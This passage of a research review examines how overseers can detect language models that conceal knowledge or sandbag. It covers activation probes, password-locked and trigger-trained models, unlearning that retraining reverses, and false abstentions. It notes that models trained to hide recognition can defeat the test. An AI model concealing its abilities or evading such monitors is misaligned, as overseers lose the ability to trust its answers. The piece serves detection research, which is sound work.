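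3. On a new question, give each option the score r = x · w, where x is its activation. The option with the highest score is the recognised answer.
4. Subtract the score of the option the model gave from the highest score. Dingeto calls the result D:

D = (highest r) − (r of the option given).

Suppose each activation is a list of two numbers. On one training question, the right option's activation is (4, 1) and the wrong ones average (1, 1), a difference of (3, 0). On another, the difference is (1, 2). The average of the two differences is w = (2, 1). If the activation for Oasis on a new question is (3, 2), its score is 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

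The table gives invented scores for three models asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

| Model | Oasis | Blur | Pulp | Suede | Answer given | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Oasis | 8 − 8 = 0 |
| Concealing | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Blur | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| Ignorant | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | Pulp | 4 − 2 = 2 |

The overseer doesn't need to know the right answer to calculate D. The ignorant model has a lower D than the concealing one because none of its options stands out. Its D can still be above zero, because one option nearly always scores slightly higher than the rest and the model may give a different one. The overseer therefore needs a threshold. A model that firmly but wrongly believes the answer is Blur would score Blur highest and answer Blur, so its D would also be zero. That is correct, because the model isn't concealing anything.

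Recognition of the right answer is easiest to detect at the last token of the option. When Gemma 2 9B was instructed to deceive, its recognition of the concealed answer was 0.85 at that token, 0.79 using an average over all of the option's tokens, and 0.53 at the first token. The signal is strongest in the middle layers and mostly gone by the last ones, perhaps because by then the model is preparing the answer it will give.

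A direction fitted on only ten questions identified the concealed answer 82% of the time. A direction that Dingeto fitted on WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also worked on other subjects, identifying 81.5% of right answers on MMLU and 90% on a set of school science questions. The pre-answer direction of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues carried over less well, predicting success on trivia but not on word problems. However, all of Dingeto's tests in this comparison were multiple choice, and recognising a right answer may be a more uniform task than predicting whether the model can produce it.

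### Recognition while a model conceals

Dingeto first told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The test identified the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. Balanced accuracy gives each answer position equal weight, so a detector that always chose A would score 0.25. On questions the models didn't know, the test scored between 0.28 and 0.40. Some of that small advantage over guessing may come from partial knowledge, or from right answers that fit the wording of the question better.

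Gemma 3, one of the eight, shows how a fault in the method can look like ignorance. A few very large numbers dominated its activations, and recognition was only 0.389. When Dingeto rescaled the activations so that each number varied by a similar amount, recognition rose to 0.735. An overseer who skipped that step could easily have concluded that the model didn't know the answers.

The test also worked on models that researchers had trained to underperform. Recognition was 0.85 in a model that Dingeto trained to answer wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. In two models built by other researchers, it was 0.93 for a password-locked model and 0.90 for a "circuit-broken" model, whose training had altered its internal representations as well as its answers whenever the password was missing. The weakest result was for another of Dingeto's models, which concealed its answers in a more naturalistic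 way, by imitating a weaker model. It recognized the answers it concealed at a rate of only 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 0.74), compared with 0.34 on unknown questions. The 0.63 may be more relevant than the higher figures, because a model hiding its ability might well imitate a weaker one.

A probe could also appear to read knowledge while only reading the model's output. With two options, a lying model always gives the wrong one, so a probe can find the right answer by choosing the option the model didn't give. Dingeto found a probe that did this with a score of 0.985. When it was fitted on honest answers and tested on lies, its score fell to chance. The recognition direction passed the same test, so it doesn't seem to depend on reversing the model's output.

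Tan and colleagues give independent evidence that a concealing model can retain the information it needs to answer correctly. They propose that early layers encode the decision to underperform along one direction in the activations, and that a later layer uses it when choosing an answer letter. While each model was answering wrongly, they set its value along this direction at a single layer to the average from honest runs. This recovered at least 70% of the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 cases, with a median recovery of 96%. The cases included models instructed to underperform and models trained to do so in two ways. The inserted value was the same for every question, so it couldn't have supplied the answers.

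The same edit failed in all 15 of their circuit-broken models, but replaying the model's stored internal values for the password restored the honest answers. Dingeto's test did well on a circuit-broken model, so it may be possible to read an answer from activations even when a simple edit can't make the model give it. But the two papers used different models, which could also explain the difference.

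### Does the model use the signal?

To check whether the model uses what the probe reads, Dingeto took questions that Gemma 2 9B knew and added the recognition direction to the activations at a wrong option's tokens. The model then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. Adding the direction that makes the model output the option's letter had no effect at these tokens, so the recognition direction did more than promote a letter. In the same experiment, phi-4 chose the wrong option with the added recognition direction 12.2% of the time.

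The recognition direction can therefore influence the answer, but the change had no effect about four times in five. Dingeto also tried removing the information along the direction, but this didn't establish that the model needs it. The direction may be one of several things the model uses to choose an answer, or it may only overlap with them.

### What remains after unlearning

If recognition depends on knowledge, it should fall when a developer removes that knowledge. Dingeto tested two unlearning methods. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations for the unwanted material towards a random direction. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to avoid replying with that material.

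| Model | Method | Recognition before | Recognition after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, biology | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7B, biology | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 |

For both Gemma and Qwen, recognition on unknown questions was 0.35, so little of the signal remained after unlearning. More of it remained in Zephyr, especially after NPO.

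The effect also reached subjects that the training was meant to leave alone. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma, recognition fell to 0.34 on cybersecurity, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry. The losses on biology and chemistry are quite large, and they suggest that the training either damaged other knowledge or made it harder for the probe to read. Dingeto nevertheless treats the result as specific to cybersecurity, because the other two subjects remained readable.

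RMU changes activations, which are what the probe reads. Recognition could therefore fall because the fact is gone, or because the fact is still in the weights but no longer produces the activations the probe was built to read. The second possibility is a problem for the whole comparison.

Further training can help tell these apart. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, split a set of facts into two parts that shared as little information as possible. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn both parts, retrained it on one, and tested it on the other. If the knowledge had really gone, retraining on the first part should have done little to bring back the second. But it brought much of it back:

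| Subject | Accuracy before unlearning | After RMU | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |

The model recovered about 90% of its lost accuracy in cybersecurity and 62% in biology. Deeb and Roger had earlier recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy after every method they tested on knowledge from the model's initial training, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, a combination that Dingeto also used, and found that the unlearning didn't withstand further training either. Newer methods can resist retraining better. With the most resistant method that Xiao and colleagues tested on cybersecurity, retraining raised accuracy from 25.9% after unlearning to only 31.6%.

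Dingeto counts knowledge as erased even if further training could bring it back, so by that definition the drop in recognition is a success for the test. But an overseer can't rely on the test to find out whether someone could restore a dangerous skill with a little training. A weak signal could mean that the model never had the knowledge, that training removed it, or that training left it in the weights where the probe can't detect it.

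### Telling concealed answers from unknown ones

The figures so far measure how often the test finds the right option when a model knows it. An overseer has a harder problem, because a wrong answer may come from concealment or ignorance. To imitate this, Dingeto sorted wrong answers into two groups. An answer counted as concealed if the model's earlier, honest version had answered the question correctly in all four rotations of the options. The other group contained answers to questions that the earlier version didn't know. Dingeto notes that this rule discards questions the model answers inconsistently. Discarding them probably makes the groups easier to separate, since they would be some of the least clear cases.

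Dingeto compared D with a detector that used only the text of the options and with one that used only the model's outputs, including its confidence in each option. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | D | Text only | Outputs only | Internal and output signals combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dingeto's own, with a trigger | 0.718 | 0.517 | 0.645 | – |
| Password-locked, built by others | 0.892 | 0.660 | 0.845 | 0.929 |
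| Circuit-broken, built by others | 0.848 | 0.621 | 0.860 | 0.899 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because Dingeto used different questions for the first model and read only one of its layers, whereas he read several layers of the other two.

The AUROC of 0.718 is much less impressive than the same model's recognition figures. The test identified 82% of its concealed answers, even with a direction taken from the earlier version. But finding the right option isn't enough to separate the groups, because when a model doesn't know an answer, some option still scores highest, and D can be large if the model gives a different one.

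Suppose the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, and an overseer sets the threshold so that 5% of unknown questions raise a false alarm. A detector with an AUROC of 0.718 would then catch about 20% of concealed answers, compared with 42% at 0.848 and 54% at 0.892. The highest of these AUROCs is similar to the average of about 0.86 for skin conductance in laboratory tests of people.

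The outputs alone did nearly as well as D on the password-locked model and slightly better on the circuit-broken one. Both models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which made the concealment easier to detect from the outputs. Combining outputs and activations worked best, so the activations must contain some information that the outputs don't.

Reading a model's activations should be more useful when the model conceals confidently. Dingeto tested this with Gemma 2 9B by comparing its deceptive and honest answers to the same questions. As the model became more confident in its wrong answers, the AUROC of a detector based on its outputs fell from 0.99 to 0.68, while that of a detector based on its activations stayed near 0.95. This supports reading activations, but it doesn't show that they can separate confident concealment from ignorance, because the model knew the answer to every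 question in the comparison.

### Questions without a list of options

Most real questions don't come with four options, so Dingeto builds a list of candidate answers by sampling the model both under conditions that bring out its knowledge and under the conditions being tested. Dingeto then adds each candidate after the question as a short completion and reads the model's activations at the candidate's last token.

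When an honest model had produced both right and wrong answers to a trivia question, the test used the model's activations to choose the right one 71% of the time, compared with 42% for guessing and 56% for choosing the model's most frequent answer. With a model trained to sandbag, the test identified the concealed answer 74% of the time, but a method that used only the text scored 68%. Much of the test's success there may therefore come from how well the right answer fits the question.

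D worked poorly here because a list built from the model's own answers always contains something the model recognises to some degree. Dingeto instead used the highest recognition score in the list, expecting it to be high for a concealed answer and low for an unknown one. This score gave an AUROC of 0.776, about 0.12 higher than a detector based on behaviour.

Another advantage of the highest score is that it can be calculated when the model says "I don't know", whereas D needs an answer from the model to compare with the recognised one. But Dingeto's multiple-choice experiments tested models that gave wrong answers, and a model trained to claim ignorance might have different activations.

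The list is also hard to build without knowing how to elicit the concealed answer, because an answer that the model never produces in any sample won't be on the list unless the overseer adds it. If the overseer has a prompt or password that elicits the answer, that already shows the model can give it, so the test adds less. The test would be most useful when the overseer knows the right answer but not the password, or can compile a list of plausible answers from other sources.

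### Which models the test could audit

Dingeto calls the method "reference-free" because it doesn't need a separate honest model or a large collection of statements labelled true and false. The label is somewhat misleading for detecting concealment, because Dingeto calculates D by taking the direction from the same model before anyone trained it to sandbag or unlearn, then applying it to the later version. A developer checking its own unlearning would have that earlier checkpoint, and someone checking whether a published model had been tampered with might have it too, but an outside tester usually wouldn't. If a model began to conceal things during its original training, there may be no earlier version that both knew the answers and gave them honestly.

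The evidence also comes from a small number of models. Dingeto trained several of them only once, so it isn't clear how much the results would vary between runs, and tested the free-form detector on one model. Researchers had caused the concealment in every model through instructions or training. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may reveal their abilities more easily than models that sandbag because of their own goals or reasoning. Recognition could likewise expose concealment more easily in models that researchers made to conceal, especially given the weaker result for the model that imitated a less capable one.

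A model can also show strong recognition of an answer it honestly can't recall. Dingeto reports that a model trained to hide its recognition can defeat the test, so weak recognition supports a claim of ignorance only if nobody has trained the model to hide it.

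## The case that most gaps between knowledge and answer are innocent

Dingeto's test looks for a model whose activations favour one answer while its reply gives another. But ordinary models do this too, without withholding anything. A model can compute the right answer and lose it at the last step, or store a fact that it can't produce when asked. One word in the prompt can also make it decline a question it could have answered.

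If innocent gaps are common and concealment is rare, most of the gaps an overseer finds will be innocent, and any one gap is only weak evidence of concealment. To estimate how common innocent gaps are, we need to measure models that nobody has trained or told to hide anything.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They gave it logical premises and asked whether a conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. For example, one valid conclusion was that an application builds successfully and a testing system marks a module as tested. The invalid version swapped the application and the module.

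The model answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The problems came in 30 logical forms, and the researchers always tested the probe on a form they had left out of its training, so the probe can't simply have memorised the forms.

Most of this information had reached the output. Ranking the conclusions by the model's margin, the YES logit minus the NO logit, gave an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe. But every margin was above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, so the model answered YES to every conclusion. The researchers fitted one new threshold on 29 of the forms, applied it to the thirtieth, and repeated this for each form. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

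Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell to 0.01 standard deviations above zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the order of the conclusions by margin stayed roughly the same (a rank correlation of 0.79). Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, more than the new threshold did, so reasoning probably adds some computation as well.

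The offset depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and order of options, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (a rank correlation of −0.93), but the quality of the ranking changed much less. A model can therefore look competent under one prompt and incompetent under another, which an overseer looking for sandbagging could easily mistake for deliberate underperformance.

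Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to diagnose what has gone wrong. They tested the diagnosis by giving the same model a second task, in which an ant follows moves such as "move 3 units left" and the model must say whether a stated final position is right. The false positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the model could not tell from the position alone whether it was right.

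| Diagnosis | Probe | Margin | Closest measured case (probe, margin) | What would improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Logic problems: 0.964, 0.887 | A new threshold or worked examples |
| "Concealed" | High | Near 0.5 | Short ant paths: 0.704, 0.587 | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Longer ant paths: 0.581, 0.538 | Nothing that only reads what the model has computed |

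A verdict is "concealed" here if it can be detected with the probe but the margin doesn't reflect it, whether or not the model is withholding it. Part of the verdict was concealed in this sense on the short paths, although nobody had trained the model to hide the ant's location.

A model can also be miscalibrated on purpose. A developer could train a model to answer NO to every question on some subject, and if the training worked by shifting the threshold, the probe and the margin would look much as they did in Qwen3-0.6B. The diagnosis shows where the information is lost, but not why. In Qwen3-0.6B, the base version already leaned towards YES by 2.6 standard deviations before any training to follow instructions, which suggests an innocent cause.

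In another of the experiments, the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters. Under one order of the options, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning that it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. A model that answered according to such a margin could score far below chance because it had mixed up the letters, without trying to avoid the right answers.

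The probe's score of 0.964 also overstates how much logic the model had worked out. Without the premises, a probe still scored 0.817, because many of the false conclusions were implausible on their own. When the false conclusion was a grammatical sentence that used the same words with their roles swapped, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the model was also computing something about the argument.

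Misplaced thresholds may be mainly a problem of small models. At 4 and 8 billion parameters, the margin ranked the logic problems almost as well as the probe did (0.979 against 0.989 at 4 billion, and 0.980 against 0.989 at 8 billion), and the threshold was close to where it should be. When the models could write freely, the 8-billion model still scored lower than the 4-billion one, 85% against 93%, because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Villuri and colleagues tested no larger models, and both of their tasks were artificial.

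### Facts that are stored but don't come back

In the logic task, the model only had to judge a conclusion it was given. An open question also requires it to produce the answer. Calderon and colleagues measured how often models fail to produce facts they have stored.

They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each, and put every question eight times to 13 models, with reasoning switched on and off. If a model gets c replies right and i replies wrong, its grade on the question is

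g = c / (c + i).

A grade above 0.5 is a pass. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tests that supply the original passage, and as known if it passes all four ordinary questions. The researchers set different standards because reproducing a fact in any context is evidence that the model stores it, while a model that knows a fact should still answer correctly when the question is reworded or reversed. Together the tests sort facts into five profiles.

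| Profile | Encoded? | Known without reasoning? | Known with reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

The strongest models in the study, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. But they couldn't recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning, and couldn't recall 11 to 12% even with reasoning. Over 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were recall failures, and the proportion was higher for the stronger models.

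Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but didn't know directly, compared with only 5 to 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. We would expect a smaller difference if reasoning mostly helped models guess or work answers out from other facts. Reasoning also made right answers more consistent across the eight replies, which counts against the idea that it simply gives a model more varied attempts.

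Making a model larger doesn't obviously fix this, because a model that stores more facts also has more that it can fail to recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% of facts to 23%, but recall failures became more common, reaching 40% without reasoning.

The pattern of failures looks like difficulty with retrieval, though we can't rule out that one of these models was hiding something. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts and 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. It is hard to see why a model would conceal facts more often when fewer people read about them.

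The direction of a question also affects recall. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74% when it was reversed. But in multiple-choice versions of the same questions, reversed questions were easier than those in the original order for nine of the 13 models, and about equally hard for the other four.

The question about the Boardwalk club is a reversed question of this kind, so a model that can't name the band may still pick Oasis from a list. A recognition signal like Dingeto's could then mark Oasis as the right answer, and an honest "I don't know" would look like a lie. **Recognition alone can't prove that a free-form "I don't know" was false.** The overseer also needs evidence that the model could have produced the answer without seeing it.

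The objection is much weaker when the model is given a list of options. If it recognises Oasis in the list but answers "Blur", failed recall can't explain the error, because the model didn't need to recall anything. Most of Dingeto's experiments gave the model such a list.

The size of the recall gap also depends partly on how recall is defined, since a model that answers three of the four questions correctly still counts as failing to recall the fact. A model probably fails a single question about a stored fact less than 25 to 33% of the time. The encoding test could also be too generous, since its passage averages 116 words and may help a model guess, although the researchers chose facts that were hard to guess and kept reasoning off.

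A bigger limitation for our purposes is that these failures are nearly all wrong answers. The grading excludes replies in which the model didn't attempt an answer, was only partly right, or said something impossible to check, which together made up less than 5% of the total. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model replies "I don't know" to a question about something it has stored.

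### Abstaining for reasons other than ignorance

There is more direct evidence that a model may claim ignorance of things it can work out. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, on 1,000 logic questions whose answer was always true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. When the researchers removed that option, the models got about 66% of the questions they had answered "Unknown" right, where guessing would give 50%.

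The word itself hardly mattered, since the models abstained nearly as often when the researchers replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular". One reply described "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty". When asked whether the fault lay with themselves or with the question, the models chose the question at least 94.6% of the time.

If the models knew the answers to a share k of the questions they abstained on and guessed the rest, their accuracy on those questions would be k + (1 − k)/2. Setting this to 0.66 gives k = 0.32. On this rough estimate, about a third of the abstentions were on questions the models could answer, and the other two thirds may have been sensible. The effect was also small on ordinary four-option questions, and weaker in larger models.

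Even so, a third is a lot. If the prompt without the extra option counts as an honest condition, then by the behavioural definition these models concealed hundreds of answers because of a single added word. In 40.6% of the abstentions, a separate classifier labelled the model's written reasoning as having reached the right conclusion before the model replied "Unknown".

One reason may be that models handle different kinds of refusal with partly shared machinery. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, compared prompts that differed in only one phrase. For missing knowledge, they paired questions about real things, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, with questions about invented ones, such as the novel *Starlight Reverie*. The difference between the two sets' average activations gave a direction for abstaining out of ignorance. They found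 directions for ambiguous questions and harmful requests in the same way.

In Qwen3-4B, the cosine similarities between these directions were 0.09 to 0.19, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The overlap is small, but the similarity between two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would typically be only about 0.02 away from zero. The overlap also affected behaviour. When the researchers asked who played an invented character in a film, the model replied that it was unsure, but after they subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests, it made up an actress. Training that makes a model more cautious about dangerous subjects could therefore change how readily it claims ignorance of harmless ones.

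Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using 213 sets of four contrasting prompts. Refusals based on safety and on ignorance shared a direction, and the signals for safety carried over to ignorance more strongly than the reverse. The two kinds separated mainly in the upper layers, so a refusal seems to begin before its reason is determined. If so, a model could sometimes say "I don't know" when the refusal began for another reason. Itai and colleagues tested only two models, both small, so it isn't clear how far any of this extends.

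Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, traced the decision itself in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They defined a margin much like the one for YES and NO:

margin = (highest logit of any token that begins an answer) − (highest logit of any token that begins an abstention).

A positive margin means the model will probably answer. The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable ones.

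The researchers then looked for the attention heads and other components responsible. They attached an adjustable gate to each component and checked which gates stayed open under pressure to close and which stayed closed under pressure to open. A median of 5.2% of the components mattered. The ones that favour answering act earlier and build up a lead that the later ones, which favour abstaining, are often too weak to overturn. Nguyen and colleagues call the result a failure of control rather than of knowledge. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same kind of gap in reasoning models, which carry signals that a question is unanswerable but answer it anyway.

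Those errors are the opposite of concealment, since the model says too much. But models also abstained when they shouldn't have. A small classifier trained on the components' activations made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did, and cut false abstentions by a factor of 2.5. A tenfold increase in the output of the components that favour answering nearly eliminated false abstentions. This makes it harder to interpret experiments like that of Niyigaba and colleagues, who restored an underperforming model's abilities by switching off some of its attention heads. If an edit to a model's internals can also turn an innocent "I don't know" into an answer, a successful edit doesn't by itself show that the model was concealing anything.

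Researchers can also easily misread what activations represent. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Probes on their activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for classifiers that used the models' confidence in their answers. But the unanswerable questions were about different subjects and used different vocabulary, so a classifier based only on which words were in the question reached 0.87. The difference between the probe and confidence scores may therefore overstate the gap between what the models register and what they express.

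Wagner therefore tried real questions from Reddit users, some of which rested on a false assumption. Those questions were much harder to tell from the others by their wording.

| What the detector used | Benchmark of unanswerable questions | Reddit questions with false assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.78 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.49–0.58 |
| Words in the question | 0.87 | 0.59 |

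A much smaller gap remains. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound did no better than 0.67. Llama-3.1-8B objected to none of the false assumptions until Wagner told it to point them out. It then objected to 74% of them, but also to 57% of the sound ones. As with the logic problems, the prompt mostly moved a threshold. When a probe chose which questions came with the instruction, the model objected to 42% of the false assumptions and only 14% of the sound ones, so its activations held useful information that it hadn't been using.

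Answerability is also different from knowledge. On Gemma 2 2B, the answerability score averaged 0.90 for questions the model got right, 0.86 for answerable questions it got wrong, and −0.90 for unanswerable ones. The Boardwalk question has an answer, so it would probably score high whether or not the model had stored anything about Oasis. An overseer who mistook this score for a pre-answer signal would find almost every honest "I don't know" suspicious.

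Still, a model's "I don't know" seems to be a real but noisy sign of ignorance. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that pushing activations along a direction for unanswerability makes a model abstain. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that four models' abstentions could be predicted from the probabilities they gave to their answers and from their stated confidence ratings, and that each measure improved the prediction made from the other. The models' abstentions depended on the stated ratings even though these tracked correctness less well than the probabilities did.

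### The reply from research on hidden knowledge

Research on "hidden knowledge" suggests that overseers can gain quite a lot by reading activations, though they may gain little if most of what a probe finds is already in the output, as it was in the logic problems.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let models answer at length and read their activations at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, a probe on these activations separated Mistral-7B's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on the model's outputs. For Llama 3 8B, the scores were 0.83 and 0.79.

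The probe then chose one of 30 sampled answers to each question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions, mostly those where the model showed no preference for the right answer or usually gave a wrong one. In these cases, the probe could use the model's activations to identify a right answer that the model did not favour when sampled.

However, a probe trained on one task rarely beat the output measures on another unless the two tasks needed similar skills. The researchers also left refusals out of their error-detection data, so the probe had no examples of answers like "I don't know" to learn from.

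Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition. They take every pair made of one right and one wrong answer to a question, and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K is much like an AUROC within a single question, except that tied scores get no credit. It depends on where the scores come from. A model has hidden knowledge if scores from its activations give a higher average K than any score from its outputs.

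The researchers' example is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. They scored each answer in three ways: Gemma 2 9B's probability of generating it, the model's probability of replying "True" when asked whether it was correct, and the output of a linear probe.

| Candidate answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
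|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The model would usually say BMW, but the probe scores both right answers above all four wrong ones. The top score is only 0.465, though, so if the scores are read as probabilities, every answer on the list is more likely wrong than right. Ranking an answer above the others shows a weaker kind of knowledge than being confident that it is right.

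Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best output score's. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. A misplaced threshold can't explain this, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking.

For 9% of all questions, a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong one when Gekhman and colleagues added it to the candidate answers by hand. Nobody had trained these models to conceal anything, and the researchers compare the cases to human tip-of-the-tongue states. But an overseer who saw only the activations and the replies might think the model was concealing the answer.

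So the reply supports reading activations, but it also provides some of the best evidence for the innocent view. The two sides overlap, too. Three of the five researchers behind *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* also worked on *Inside-Out*, and Calderon and colleagues suggest that some hidden knowledge may be encoded facts that the right prompt would bring out.

It is less clear how much of the 40% comes from knowledge. The probe was trained on about 2,000 questions about the same four subjects as the test (spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors), while the output scores had no such training. The researchers kept the test facts out of the training data, but the probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. In the Volvo example, a classifier that ranked answers higher for sharing a word with the question would also have put both right answers first.

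Villuri and colleagues show how well visible features of a text can predict whether it is correct. They asked models to write their own conclusions, and a classifier that used ten such features, including length and completeness, detected the correct ones with an AUROC of 0.947 for a 4-billion-parameter model. Probes on the activations reached 0.818. They point out that earlier work on hidden knowledge had no such control. Visible features are probably less of a problem in *Inside-Out*, because the names of companies and spouses offer fewer clues than whole sentences do, but finding out how much less would require running the control.

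The model in the logic experiments always had a candidate conclusion to judge, so those experiments can't show whether a model could have produced a fact unaided. The close match between probe and output at 8 billion parameters also may not hold for obscure facts, since Gemma 2 9B, which is about the same size, had the largest gap between knowledge and answer in *Inside-Out*. Calderon and colleagues studied only behaviour, so they can't say whether a probe would recognise the facts their models had encoded but failed to recall.

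Whatever explains the probe's advantage, we can estimate how often it would mislead an overseer who treated every mismatch as concealment. With the right answer always on the list, the probe ranked it first for 32.0% of questions, averaged over the three models, while the models' ordinary answers were right for 21.2%. So for at least 10.8% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first but the model gave a wrong one. Since the models answered 78.8% of questions wrongly, at least one wrong answer in eight would have looked like concealment.

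An overseer could reduce these false alarms by acting only on large differences in score, as Dingeto does. But Dingeto measured them on questions whose answers the model didn't know, and facts that a model stores but can't recall are likely to produce more false alarms.

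## Whether the signals hold when concealment is trained in

An overseer also needs to know how often a signal would miss concealment. Much of the evidence so far comes from models that were answering honestly or that researchers had told to give wrong answers. When a researcher tells a model to lie, the instruction is in the prompt and can affect the activations at every later token, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. A model trained to conceal needs no instruction, so a probe that relied on one would miss the concealment.

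Training also makes it less certain that the model is concealing anything. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, the training might have changed its belief, or it might have learned to produce the words as a reflex, with nothing inside it that marks them as false. The model is lying only in the first case, so a detector that finds no lie may have failed or may be right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test a detector, because they can't confidently label examples as deceptive or honest.

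Most research on trained concealment has tested lie detectors, which look for signs that a model is saying something it believes to be false. Pre-answer and recognition signals instead measure what the model knows, and the overseer compares that with the reply. Training could defeat one kind of detector and not the other. For example, if a model gives wrong answers automatically, its activations might not mark them as lies, but it might still recognise the right answer in a list. A lie detector's failure is therefore only indirect evidence about whether a knowing signal would fail.

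### How researchers check what a model believes

The usual way to check whether a model is lying under pressure is to remove the pressure and ask again. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,500 situations that give a model a reason to state a particular falsehood, such as writing a press statement for a company with something to hide, and tests models on each one in three steps.

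1. Put the model in the situation and record what it asserts.
2. Ask about the same fact neutrally, three times. If the fact has a yes-or-no answer, ask two more questions that depend on it.
3. If the neutral answers agree, treat them as the model's belief, and count a lie if the assertion contradicts it.

If the model's neutral answers disagree, or it doesn't know, it has "no belief" and can't be lying. This test separates lies from ignorance by behaviour alone, much as Dingeto's honest condition does. It seems to work better on larger models, whose neutral answers agree more often.

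The labels are good but not perfect. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with their automated procedure on 86.4% of them. When they asked GPT-4o outside the test situations whether its earlier statements were true, its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time. If about one label in seven is wrong, even a perfect lie detector would appear to make mistakes. MASK also counts evasive replies separately and doesn't measure omissions, so a false "I don't know", the case that matters most here, would probably not count as a lie.

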